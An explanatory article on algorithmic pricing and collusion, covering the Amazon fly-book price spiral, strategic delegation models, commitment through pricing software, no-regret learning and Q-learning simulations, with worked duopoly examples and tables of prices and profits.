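# Algorithmic pricing, bidding and trading: who controls market outcomes when firms set only the goals

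## What firms choose and what markets produce

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set a firm's prices. The firm supplies a rule or a goal, and a program turns it into a price, sometimes many times a day. Hotels and airlines have used such programs for decades, and online marketplaces later brought them to small sellers. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which over a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. Advertisers similarly use software to bid for advertising space, and trading firms use it to place orders on exchanges. Older programs follow rules that a person wrote, but newer ones learn by trial and error which prices earn the most, with little guidance.

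A firm that uses such a program decides only for itself, but the prices customers pay and the quantities they buy depend on how all the firms' decisions interact. People could therefore control every program in a market, in the sense of choosing its goal, and still have little say over the resulting prices and quantities.

### The book about flies

Two booksellers on Amazon gave a small example of this in the spring of 2011. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen (2011) described how a member of his laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology book by Peter Lawrence. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen kept watching the page and worked out how the two sellers of new copies, profnath and bordeebook, set their prices. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983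 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

In each round, profnath sets its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and bordeebook then sets its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price, which raises bordeebook's price by almost 27 percent. According to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, the more expensive copy was first priced at $2,198,177.95. Ten rounds would bring it within $50 of the $23,698,655.93 peak that Eisen recorded on 18 April. Even from an ordinary price of $135, the same two rules would reach that peak in about 51 rounds, or some seven weeks at one round a day.

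Neither rule looks dangerous on its own, but together they make the price climb without limit if the product of their two multipliers is above 1, and fall if it is below 1. The rule profnath used always undercuts the rival, so the price would have fallen towards zero if both sellers had used it. Undercutting rules were fairly common. For example, software for Amazon sellers could hold a price $1 below a rival's, according to a Financial Times report cited by Hern (2012) in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*.

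Eisen could only guess at the sellers' motives, but both of the aims he suggested make sense for a bookseller. He thought profnath owned a copy and wanted it to be slightly cheaper than any other. His preferred explanation for bordeebook was that it had no copy and would buy one elsewhere once a customer ordered. On this account, bordeebook needed a margin over the other seller's price and trusted its much longer record of good reviews to attract the customer.

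On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had looked at it, and bordeebook's rule then set its own price at $134.97. This correction by one seller ended the spiral but did not immediately restore an orderly market for the book. A week after the peak, bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy while another large bookseller offered a better one for $197.67 (The Register, *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m*, 2011).

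### Four kinds of control

A firm that hands pricing to software may keep some of four kinds of control and lose others. The first is setting the objective, such as being the cheapest seller or earning the most profit. The second is choosing the individual action, which is the price the firm posts on a given day. The third is foresight, which is knowing what the firm's choices and its rivals' choices will produce together. The fourth is the power to change that joint result.

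Both booksellers had chosen their objectives and left the setting of each price to a program. Nobody typed in a price of $23 million, although somebody at each firm had picked the rule that generated it. Neither seller foresaw the result, which would have required knowing the other's multiplier, or at least considering what would happen if the other seller was also using a program. But both could have changed the result at any time. Either could have withdrawn its listing, and a price ceiling in either program would have stopped the climb for both. Eisen remarked that the programs had no built-in "sanity check".

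People can also foresee a result without being able to change it. A shopkeeper may see that prices in the town are about to rise, but have too small a business to affect them. And someone who sets no prices, such as the owner of the marketplace or a regulator, may be able to change the result. So "nobody intended this price", "nobody could have prevented this price" and "nobody gained from this price" are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

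### Unplanned prices before software

Market prices were unplanned long before anyone wrote a pricing program. The idea that people can produce outcomes nobody designed is older than economics as a profession. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote that nations stumble upon establishments that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". He was writing about laws and governments rather than prices. One of his examples was the man who first claimed a field and meant to leave it to his heirs, without seeing that he was laying the foundation of civil law. Ferguson also argued that grand plans fail because whoever schemes for others is opposed by every person who prefers to scheme for himself.

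The economist Friedrich Hayek made the corresponding argument about prices in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a new use for the metal, its price rises. Users economize, and some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too. Eventually thousands of people have adjusted to an event that hardly any of them have heard of. They don't need to know which event occurred, only that tin costs more.

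In Hayek's example, a user of tin chooses his own goals and purchases, but he does not foresee the world price of tin and cannot move it. Hayek thought the economy was better for this. The relevant knowledge is spread among too many people for any one mind to collect, and prices let each person act on the part he has. Hayek thought it unfortunate that the price system is "not the product of human design", because he was convinced that people would have hailed it as a triumph if somebody had built it on purpose and its users had understood how far their decisions reach.

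If Hayek is right, an unplanned price does not by itself show that people have lost anything, because no one controls the aggregate outcome in an ordinary market. This matters for the gradual disempowerment argument, according to which people could lose their influence over economies and states little by little as AI systems take over the work.

But Hayek's defence depends on prices carrying information about scarcity. The price of the fly book rose more than tenfold within days without any news about its supply or demand, because each seller's program was reacting to the other's reaction. Hayek also did not extend his praise to monopoly, which he described as a halfway house between central planning and competition because it delegates planning to organized industries. On this view, a cartel's price is a planned price. It is harder to classify a market where firms end up at the price a cartel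 would choose although no cartel exists. Recognizing such a market requires knowing both the price a cartel would choose and the price competition would have produced.

### Two firms and two benchmarks

A market with two firms, which economists call a duopoly, is small enough to solve by hand. Let the firms sell similar products that cost nothing to make. Firm 1 charges p₁, firm 2 charges p₂, and firm 1 sells

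q₁ = 1 − p₁ + 0.5p₂

units. Firm 2's sales follow the same formula with the subscripts swapped. If firm 1 raises its price by 0.1, it loses 0.1 units of sales; if its rival raises its price by 0.1, firm 1 gains 0.05.

Firm 1's profit is p₁(1 − p₁ + 0.5p₂). For any p₂, this is highest where its derivative with respect to p₁, 1 − 2p₁ + 0.5p₂, equals zero. Firm 1's best price is therefore 0.5 + 0.25p₂, and firm 2's best reply has the same form. Both conditions hold only when each firm charges 2/3. Each then sells 2/3 of a unit and earns 4/9, or about 0.444. This is the competitive benchmark. Neither firm can gain by changing its own price alone in a single round, which makes it what economists call a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. The competitive price is well above the cost of zero because the products differ a little, so each firm keeps some customers even when it charges slightly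 more than its rival.

If one owner runs both firms and sets a common price p, each firm sells 1 − 0.5p and earns p − 0.5p², which peaks at p = 1. This is the joint-profit price, which a monopolist or a perfect cartel would set. Each firm then sells half a unit and earns 0.5. Compared with the competitive benchmark, the price is 50 percent higher and buyers get 25 percent less, while each firm's profit rises by only 12.5 percent.

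The higher price is unstable if each firm considers only the current round. When firm 2 charges 1, firm 1 does best by charging 0.75, which earns it 0.5625 and leaves firm 2 with 0.375. Firm 2's best reply to 0.75 is 0.6875, and firm 1's best reply to that is about 0.672. The replies continue towards 2/3, and each one cuts the remaining distance to a quarter. These replies settle down, whereas the booksellers' replies drove prices away from any resting point. With either pair of rules, a person working by hand would get the same numbers as a program. Keeping the price high takes both firms, so either one can bring it down alone.

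Any price above 2/3 in this market is a supracompetitive price, whatever caused it. To say how far the firms have moved from competition towards a perfect cartel, researchers use the profit gain, which Calvano and colleagues write as

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ).

Here π̄ is the average profit per firm, πᴺ the profit at the competitive benchmark and πᴹ the profit at the joint-profit price. If both firms charge 0.8, each sells 0.6 units and earns 0.48, so the profit gain is (0.48 − 0.444) / (0.5 − 0.444), or 0.64. The table gives this and other values.

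| Price that both firms charge | Sales per firm | Profit per firm | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.667 (competitive) | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.480 | 0.64 |
| 1.00 (joint-profit) | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.480 | 0.64 |
| 2.00 | 0 | 0 | −8 |

The profit gain measures the share of the extra profit that firms collect, not how far they raise the price. At a price of 0.8, the firms have covered only 40 percent of the distance between the two benchmark prices but already collect 64 percent of the extra profit. Above the joint-profit price, the profit gain falls because customers leave. A price of 1.2 yields the same profit gain as 0.8, although buyers pay 50 percent more. At 2 nobody buys, and the firms do far worse than under competition. The fly book was presumably in that region, with a price that was supracompetitive by any standard but of no use to either seller.

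An average can also hide which firm benefits. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) therefore computes the profit gain for each firm as well as for the pair. In the case above, where firm 1 charges 0.75 and firm 2 charges 1, the profit gain is 2.125 for firm 1 and −1.25 for firm 2. A reader who saw only the average, 0.44, would think both firms were earning moderately high profits.

Researchers still use this measure for newer systems. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) applies it to a simulated market in which a unit costs $1, the competitive price is $1.473 and the joint-profit price is $1.925. Researchers can calculate these two benchmark prices in a simulation because they wrote the demand formula themselves. In a real market, someone has to estimate demand and costs first, and an error in either shifts both benchmarks.

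### Collusion and mistake

Firms can reach a price of 1 in the duopoly by quite different routes, and the profit gain is 1 in every case.

The familiar route is explicit collusion, in which firms communicate and agree on the price. People at the firms intend and foresee the result. The firms can collude directly or through a common party, as plaintiffs alleged of landlords who took rent recommendations from the software company RealPage.

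In tacit collusion, firms keep prices high by responding to one another, without an agreement or any communication. Suppose each firm charges 1 as long as the other does, and goes back to 2/3 for a while if the other cuts its price. A firm that drops to 0.75 earns 0.5625 instead of 0.5, a gain of 0.0625 for one round. In each round of retaliation it earns 0.444 instead of 0.5, a loss of about 0.056. Two such rounds outweigh the gain unless the firm cares very little about the future, so it keeps its price at 1. Calvano and colleagues point out that antitrust policy typically targets only explicit agreements, which leaves tacit collusion largely out of its reach, even where buyers pay the same price as they would under an explicit agreement.

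High prices can also come from a mistake. Suppose the two firms' prices happen to move together, and each firm's program estimates demand from its own prices and sales while ignoring the rival. In that data, sales fall by only 0.5 for each unit increase in price, because the rival's matching increase offsets the other half of the loss. Each program therefore estimates demand as 1 − 0.5p and settles on a price of 1. No threat holds the price up, and either firm could earn 0.5625 by cutting its price alone, but neither program has data that would reveal this. Calvano and colleagues mention this sort of "collusion by mistake" among the revenue management systems that hotels and airlines use, when those systems ignore competitors in estimating demand.

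Researchers disagree about how much the distinction matters. Many economists reserve the word collusion for prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call such cases genuine collusion, and call it spurious collusion when algorithms keep prices high only because they are missing chances to earn more. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* instead treats profits above the competitive level as achievable only through collusion. The duopoly with the faulty demand estimates is a counterexample, because its firms earn the full cartel profit even though neither would retaliate if the other cut its price.

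Calvano and colleagues argued in their 2020 article that firms would quickly abandon algorithms that grossly fail to optimize, so spurious collusion should rarely last long enough to worry an antitrust authority. That holds if the owner can see the failure. In the duopoly, the owner sees a profit of 0.5, which is more than competition would yield, and has no obvious reason to complain. The accounts don't show the missed 0.0625. Such a program seems more likely to survive until somebody tries a lower price.

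Researchers also try to tell the cases apart with this kind of experiment, forcing one algorithm to cut its price and watching how the other responds. A temporary price war followed by a return to the old price points to tacit collusion, while the absence of any punishment points to a mistake. Xavier Lambin, an economist at ESSEC Business School, doubts that even this test is conclusive. He argues that simultaneous learning alone can lead algorithms to high prices, and that the apparent punishments can be spurious. If he is right, researchers can misread why prices are high even when they observe everything the algorithms do.

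## What theory says when every firm sets its own goal

In a mathematical model, the reason prices are high is known, because the economist writes down each firm's goal and works out the prices that follow. Economists used such models to study delegation long before pricing software was common. They asked what an owner should tell a human manager to maximize.

### Owners and managers

An owner without competitors should tell the manager to maximize profit, but an owner with a rival can sometimes earn more profit by giving the manager a different goal. Economists call this strategic delegation. John Vickers made an early version of the argument in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985), with managers who care about output as well as profit. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied managers whose pay depends on a mix of profit and sales revenue.

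In their model each owner first chooses a weight α and tells the manager to maximize

α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue.

The managers then compete, knowing each other's instructions. Since profit is revenue minus cost, the formula equals revenue minus α times cost. A manager with a weight of 0.8 on profit therefore acts as if each unit cost 20 percent less than it does, and so sells more.

Two firms make the same product at a cost of 1 per unit. Each manager chooses a quantity, and the market price is 2 − Q, where Q is total output. If both managers maximize profit, each makes a third of a unit, the price is 1.33 and each firm earns 0.111. If owner 1 instead has manager 1 maximize a goal with a weight of 0.8 on profit and 0.2 on revenue, manager 1 expands output to 0.467. Manager 2 anticipates this and cuts output to 0.267, because extra units would push the price down further. The price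 falls to 1.27, but firm 1 sells so much more that its profit rises to 0.124.

Owner 2 can do the same. In this market, owner 1's best weight is 1 − α₂/4, where α₂ is owner 2's weight, and owner 2's best weight follows the same formula. Each owner's weight is the best response to the other's only when both are 0.8. Each firm then produces 0.4 units, the price is 1.20 and each firm earns 0.08.

| Weight on profit, firm 1 | Weight on profit, firm 2 | Price | Profit, firm 1 | Profit, firm 2 |
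|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.27 | 0.124 | 0.071 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.080 | 0.080 |

Each owner fully controls its own firm's goal, yet both earn 28 percent less than if both had made profit the goal. They may foresee this, but an owner who returns to a weight of 1 alone earns even less, 0.071, so foresight doesn't help without an agreement. Buyers gain, since the price is 10 percent lower and they buy 20 percent more.

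The result depends on each manager knowing the other's instructions. If manager 2 did not know that manager 1 had been told to chase sales, manager 2 would have no reason to produce less, and owner 1 would gain nothing by distorting the goal. Fershtman and Judd argue that firms rarely change such contracts, so managers would presumably work out one another's incentives over time. The distortion also shrinks as the number of competitors grows. With ten firms, each owner would put a weight of about 0.91 on profit.

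In theory, each owner could instead order its manager to produce a fixed third of a unit, which a rival could not influence, and both owners would earn 0.111 again. Fershtman and Judd think this works only if the owners know what demand and costs will be. Otherwise the owners want managers who can respond to events, and a rival owner can exploit those responses. Firms that delegate to software for its speed and flexibility seem to face the same trade-off.

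### Why price competition reverses the effect

When firms choose prices instead of quantities, the same reasoning leads to higher prices. A manager who expects a rival to charge more will also charge more, whereas a manager choosing quantities would respond to a rival's higher expected output by producing less. Each owner therefore wants a manager who is known to be reluctant to cut prices. Fershtman and Judd find that owners in this case put a weight above 1 on profit and penalize sales revenue, which makes the manager act as if each unit cost more than it does.

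In the duopoly from the previous section, where firm 1 sells 1 − p₁ + 0.5p₂ units, production costs nothing, so profit equals revenue. An owner can still get the effect by charging the manager an imaginary fee for every unit sold. If each owner chooses the best fee given the other's, both set it at 0.091. The price rises from 0.667 to 0.727 and each firm's profit from 0.444 to 0.463, a profit gain of 0.33. The owners have the same motive as before and still act independently, but this time both are better off and buyers pay more.

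### Software that answers a posted price

An owner's promise to keep a manager from cutting prices works only if the rival believes it. Pricing software makes some such promises easier to believe. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, point out that a firm usually rewrites its program less often than the program changes prices, so the firm is committed to a pricing rule until the next rewrite.

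They developed their model after finding that large online retailers update prices at very different speeds. Suppose, in the same duopoly, that firm 1 posts a price for the week, and firm 2's software reads it and immediately charges whatever is most profitable for firm 2. That best reply is 0.5 + 0.25p₁. Firm 1 knows this, so its profit is

p₁(1 − p₁ + 0.5(0.5 + 0.25p₁)) = p₁(1.25 − 0.875p₁),

which peaks at a price of 0.714. Firm 2's software answers with 0.679. Firm 1 earns 0.446 and firm 2 earns 0.460, and both amounts are above the competitive 0.444.

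Firm 1 raises its price because it now loses fewer customers by doing so. If firm 2's price stayed the same, an increase of 0.1 would reduce firm 1's sales by 0.1 units. But the software responds by raising firm 2's price by 0.025, which returns 0.0125 of those units to firm 1. The effect is smaller if the software reacts more slowly. If half of the week's customers arrive before it reacts, the prices are 0.690 and 0.672.

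Neither firm threatens the other or agrees to anything. Firm 2's software never punishes a price cut. It earns as much as it can given firm 1's price, as a competitor should, and even undercuts firm 1. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), a law review article that MacKay co-wrote, therefore treats such prices as a form of consumer harm distinct from explicit and tacit collusion.

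Firm 1 could end the arrangement by buying equally fast software. If each program then always charged its best reply to the other's price, prices would return to 0.667 and both firms would earn less. In Brown and MacKay's own example, two equally fast firms earn 1 each, while a slow firm earns 1.08 and its faster rival 1.21. The slow firm would therefore earn 8 percent more by staying slow than by matching its rival's speed, although its rival gains more.

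A different rule can raise prices much further. If firm 2's software matches firm 1's price, firm 1 in effect chooses the price for both. It does best by charging 1, the price that maximizes their joint profit, and each firm earns 0.5. But firm 2 could earn more by undercutting a rival that charges 1, so its owner would want to change the rule. For this reason, Brown and MacKay do not count matching as an equilibrium.

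Somewhat weaker responses avoid this problem. If both programs charge 0.2 plus 0.778 times the rival's price, the two prices settle at 0.9. Neither owner can gain by switching to any other rule, because the rival's program would match more than three-quarters of any price cut. The profit gain is 0.91. Brown and MacKay note that someone without detailed knowledge of demand could not tell such a rule from an ordinary competitive response. Both multiply the rival's price by a positive number, and only the size of that number differs.

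Brown and MacKay prove that rules of this simple form can support almost any combination of prices, including prices below the competitive benchmark. They expect high prices to be more common, partly because low prices require odd programs that cut the price when a rival raises it. They also simulated firms that tried different rules and kept those that raised profit, and prices tended to end up above the benchmark. Still, because the theory permits nearly every price, it shows that high prices are possible but not how often to expect them.

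*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025), by the same two economists, considers a single fast firm that commits to a rule over many periods. This firm can raise prices on its own, even if its rival thinks only about the present and could never sustain collusion. A crude version is easy to build in the duopoly. Firm 2's program charges 0.8 if firm 1 charges 1, and charges 0 if firm 1 sets any other price. Firm 1 earns 0.4 if it charges 1 and at most 0.25 if it doesn't, so it charges 1. Firm 2 then earns 0.56, more than its half of a perfect cartel's profit, while firm 1 earns less than it would under competition.

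| How firm 2 sets its price | Price, firm 1 | Price, firm 2 | Profit, firm 1 | Profit, firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time as firm 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Best reply to firm 1's posted price | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.446 | 0.460 |
| Matches firm 1's price | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 if firm 1 charges 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.560 |

The rule in the last row does contain a threat. Firm 2's owner must have designed the rule, knowingly adopted it, or used software that found it. Firm 1's owner still chooses both the goal and the price, but firm 2's rule leaves only one price worth choosing.

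### Learning without regret

The rules so far came from people who knew the demand formula. A firm that doesn't know it can use software that learns. Computer scientists judge how well such software learns by its regret, a precise measure that applies whatever the rival does. Regret is how much less the seller earned over many rounds than it would have earned by always charging the best single price, given the prices the rival actually charged.

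Formally, let u(x, y) be the seller's profit in one round from charging x when the rival charges y. An algorithm that charges x₁, x₂, …, x_T against rival prices y₁, y₂, …, y_T is a no-regret algorithm if, whatever the rival does,

Σ u(x_t, y_t) ≥ max_x Σ u(x, y_t) − r(T),

where both sums run over the T rounds and r(T)/T shrinks to zero as T grows. Suppose buyers always choose the cheaper seller, and the rival charged 0.50 on half of the days and 0.90 on the others. A constant price of 0.49 would have sold every day and earned 0.49 on average. A constant 0.89 would have sold on half of the days and earned 0.445. A no-regret seller must therefore average at least 0.49 in the long run. The seller may still have some regret, but only an amount per round that vanishes with time.

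This kind of software looks safe to allow in a market because it learns from experience how to raise its seller's profit, and nobody has programmed it to punish anyone. Prices become competitive when both sellers use suitable versions of it. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen when only one seller does.

In the paper's main model, two sellers compete for one unit of demand per round. They choose among k evenly spaced prices, from 1/k up to 1. The cheaper seller takes the whole market, and the sellers split it if their prices are equal. Buyers purchase the same total amount at any price up to 1, so a price of 1 maximizes the sellers' joint profit. The competitive price is at most 2/k, which is close to zero when the price steps are small. Each seller can see how the other sets prices, including the probabilities if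 the other picks prices at random.

One seller, the learner, adopts a no-regret algorithm. The other, the optimizer, then adopts any strategy that earns at least as much as picking prices uniformly at random. By the theorem, both sellers earn at least a fixed share of the monopoly revenue in the long run, and the average price stays above a fixed level however small the price steps become. The result holds for every no-regret algorithm, and also in a variant of the model in which the more expensive seller keeps some of the customers.

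To see why, suppose the optimizer picks a price between 0 and 1 uniformly at random every round, ignoring the learner. If the learner charges x, it sells with probability 1 − x and earns x(1 − x) on average. This is highest at x = 0.5, so the learner learns to charge about 0.5. The optimizer then makes the sale whenever its own price is below 0.5, which happens half of the time and at an average price of 0.25, so it earns 0.125 on average. The learner earns 0.25. Buyers therefore pay 0.375 on average, whereas competition would have brought the price close to zero. An optimizer that chooses its prices deliberately should earn more than 0.125.

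The learner shares in the gains because of its no-regret guarantee. If the optimizer earns an average of c per round, it must have charged c/2 or more in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds. In each of those rounds, the learner could have charged c/2 and sold to at least half of the market. Charging c/2 throughout would therefore have earned it an average of at least ½ × c/2 × c/2, or c²/8, per round, and a no-regret algorithm's average earnings cannot stay below this for long.

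These guaranteed amounts are very small, since c²/8 is about 0.002 when c is 0.125. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues therefore also computed the optimizer's best fixed mixture of prices, for grids of up to 200 prices. Each seller then earned about 0.37, and buyers paid about 0.74 on average. With 100 prices, the optimizer's mixture gives the learner almost the same average profit at every price from 0.36 to 0.98, and slightly more at the top. The learner settles on 0.98, while the optimizer usually charges less and makes most of the sales. The 0.74 figure is a numerical result and not part of the theorem.

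### Neither a threat nor a mistake

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also give an example in which prices are high without retaliation or a mistake like the faulty demand estimates in the previous section. The learner's algorithm meets a stricter standard, called no swap regret. Under this standard, the learner also could not have gained by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. The optimizer draws from the same mixture of prices in every round, whatever the learner does, so it cannot be retaliating. Neither seller can gain more than a vanishing amount per round by switching to any other algorithm, so neither is making a mistake.

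The learner does react to the optimizer's price. If the optimizer started charging very little, the learner would lower its price too, and the prospect of this may deter the optimizer much as a threat would. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues claim only that neither algorithm explicitly encodes a threat, which is true. The learner would lower its price for the same reason any competitor would, so a ban on that response would also ban competition. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest widening the definition of algorithmic collusion to cover such cases. Others prefer a narrower definition. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites an argument by the computer scientist Jason Hartline that some supracompetitive outcomes come from one firm's non-competitive behaviour and are not collusion.

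The same learning algorithm produces competitive prices against one rival and near-monopoly prices against another, so one cannot tell from the algorithm alone whether prices will be high. This complicates proposals to regulate pricing software by checking it for regret, since the check would have to cover every seller in the market. The survey *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) also divides learning algorithms into those that provably reach the competitive benchmark and those that have tended towards higher prices in simulations, either because they learned to retaliate or because of statistical errors.

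Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices become competitive if both sellers use common no-regret methods that avoid prices with a poor average record. This is reassuring, but their bound on how long it takes grows with k^(3k), where k is the number of possible prices. With only 20 possible prices, that factor is about 10⁷⁸. Convergence may be far quicker in practice, but the proof does not guarantee that it would happen within the life of a business.

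### The distance to real software

Each of these results depends on assumptions that firms' actual programs may not meet. Brown and MacKay assume that both firms know how demand responds to prices and that a program's owner leaves the rule alone for a while. A shop owner who overrides the software every morning doesn't meet the second condition, because the shop has barely committed to the rule. The booksellers in the fly book case met that condition for weeks, but nothing suggests that either had worked out a best reply.

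Arunachaleswaran and colleagues assume an optimizer that makes tolerable profits and a learner that can work out what other prices would have earned. An online shop can often see a rival's posted price, but it generally can't see the probabilities with which the rival chose that price, or how many customers would have come at a price the shop never tried. The model also assumes that total demand is fixed. Real customers stop buying when prices rise, which limits how far any pair of programs can profitably raise prices.

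There is little evidence about which learning methods firms use. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, most experimental work on algorithmic collusion uses Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, although there is no evidence that it is particularly widespread in pricing. Price records from real shops can show that one seller quickly follows another, as Brown and MacKay found, but many different rules would produce the same pattern. To identify the rule, someone would have to inspect the program or test how it responds to deliberately chosen prices.

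## Simulations of self-learning pricing algorithms

Economists have built simulated markets in which they can inspect every pricing rule. They choose a demand formula, give each firm a learning program with profit as its goal, and let the programs compete until their behaviour settles. Most of these simulations use Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis.

### How Q-learning chooses a price

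A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation, or state, the firm may be in and a column for each price it could charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit the firm will earn if it charges that price in that state and from then on always charges the price with the highest estimate. Later profits count for less, so with a discount factor δ of 0.95, a profit of 1 in the next round is worth 0.95 now.

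To study the method closely, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, cut the number of prices to two. A unit costs 1, the competitive price is 1.47 and the joint-profit price is 1.93. A firm's profit in one round is then:

| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 1.93 | 0.338 | 0.118 |
| Firm charges 1.47 | 0.368 | 0.223 |

If the state is the pair of prices from the previous round, there are four states and the table has eight cells. After each round, the program updates only the cell it has just used:

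new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the state, a the price charged, π the profit and s′ the next state. The last term is the highest estimate in the next state's row. The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets.

Suppose both firms charged 1.93 in the last round, and the program's estimate for charging 1.93 again is 5.00, the highest in its row. If both firms charge 1.93 again, the program earns 0.338 and the state stays the same. With α at 0.15, the estimate becomes 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.338 + 0.95 × 5.00), or 5.013. If the rival charges 1.47 instead, the program earns 0.118 and moves to a new row. If the best estimate in that row is 4.50, the estimate for charging 1.93 falls to 4.909. It takes about seven rounds of both firms charging 1.93 to make up for one such price cut.

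The program sometimes picks a price at random, because if it always charged the price with the highest estimate, it would never learn about the others. The chance of a random price in round t is usually e^(−βt). If β is 0.000004, every price is random at first, about two-thirds are random after 100,000 rounds, and 2 percent are after a million. Somebody has to choose α, β, δ, the list of prices and the definition of a state before the program sets its first price.

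### The experiment of Calvano and colleagues

The best-known experiment is the 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues. In their main market, two firms with a unit cost of 1 sell similar products, and firm 1's share of potential buyers is

q₁ = x₁ / (x₁ + x₂ + 1), where x₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) and x₂ = e^(4(2 − p₂)).

The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying from neither firm. About 94 percent of potential buyers buy when both firms charge the competitive price of 1.473, and 73 percent buy when both charge 1.925, the price that maximizes joint profit. The programs choose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97 and remember both firms' prices from the previous round, which gives 225 states (15 × 15) and 3,375 cells (225 states × 15 prices).

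Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of α and β. They treated a session as settled once neither program's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions settled. This took 850,000 rounds on average for α and β in the middle of the range, and several million when the programs experimented most.

The average profit gain was between 0.70 and 0.90 for every combination. It was 0.85 for the combination that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, with α at 0.15 and β at 0.000004. Prices rarely reached the joint-profit price. By the end, both firms charged the same constant price in 28 percent of sessions and different constant prices in another 37 percent. In the rest, prices moved in repeating cycles.

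Tacit collusion requires some concern for the future, and it requires memory, because a firm cannot respond to a price cut it doesn't remember. The programs mostly priced competitively when they lacked either. The profit gain was small without memory, and it was 0.16 when the discount factor δ was 0.35. A gain of 0.12 could arise merely because the nearest available price was slightly above the competitive one.

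Calvano and colleagues also calculated the best each program could have done against its rival's final strategy. In half of the sessions, both programs were doing this along the path that prices took. Across all sessions, the average shortfall was 0.2 percent.

### Forcing a price cut

To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues let each session settle, then forced one program to cut its price for a single round, to the most profitable level for that round. After that, both programs continued as they had learned. The rival cut its own price in the next round, and prices climbed back to their old level, usually within five to seven rounds.

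For example, when both firms had been charging 1.78 and one program was forced to cut its price, the rival cut its own to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. The program that cut first lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. When the forced cut was small, both programs charged even less in the next round before raising their prices again, which would not happen if prices were simply drifting back to their resting point.

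The programs never learned to retaliate forever, a strategy economists call grim trigger. With so much random pricing, one accidental price cut would have ended cooperation for a long time.

High prices also survived many changes to the market, though the profit gain fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), programs that can observe changes in demand sustain profits above the competitive level. Programs that give less weight to future profits lower prices in booms, when undercutting is most profitable, as theories of collusion predict. Timo Klein (2021) found similar punishments in a market where two firms take turns setting prices, each keeping its price for two rounds. Calvano and colleagues point out that keeping a price fixed may itself help firms coordinate, and that real software can change prices much faster.

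### Learning that comes too late

Den Boer and colleagues object that a firm would gain almost nothing from what these programs eventually learn. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, the first 165 rounds account for at least 99.9 percent of the present value of the firm's profits. In those rounds, the programs have barely begun to learn and set more than 164 of their 165 prices at random.

Random pricing looks profitable in this market only because most of the 15 prices on the list are above the competitive one. Two firms that pick at random charge 1.70 on average and achieve a profit gain of 0.50. When den Boer and colleagues centred the list on the competitive price, random pricing produced a profit gain of −0.44. Random pricing explains the programs' early profits but not their later ones, because the programs have almost stopped choosing at random by the time they settle. When Calvano and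 colleagues extended the list down to just below cost, the final profit gain stayed above 0.60.

The discount factor, δ, only makes sense together with the length of a round. If a round lasts one minute, a δ of 0.95 means that profit an hour from now is worth less than 5 percent of profit now, and no real firm discounts the future that steeply. A firm that changes its price daily and faces an annual interest rate of 3.7 percent would have a δ of about 0.9999. Even then, only the first 84,500 rounds or so matter, about a tenth of what a typical session needs. In the two-price market, den Boer and colleagues also found that collusive outcomes disappeared as δ approached 1.

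They attribute the slowness to the method. While the rival prices mostly at random, a program has nothing to gain from rewarding or punishing it. Doing so becomes worthwhile only once random pricing is rare enough, and by then both programs have to try the high price at about the same time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) agrees that programs cannot learn to collude against a rival that prices at random.

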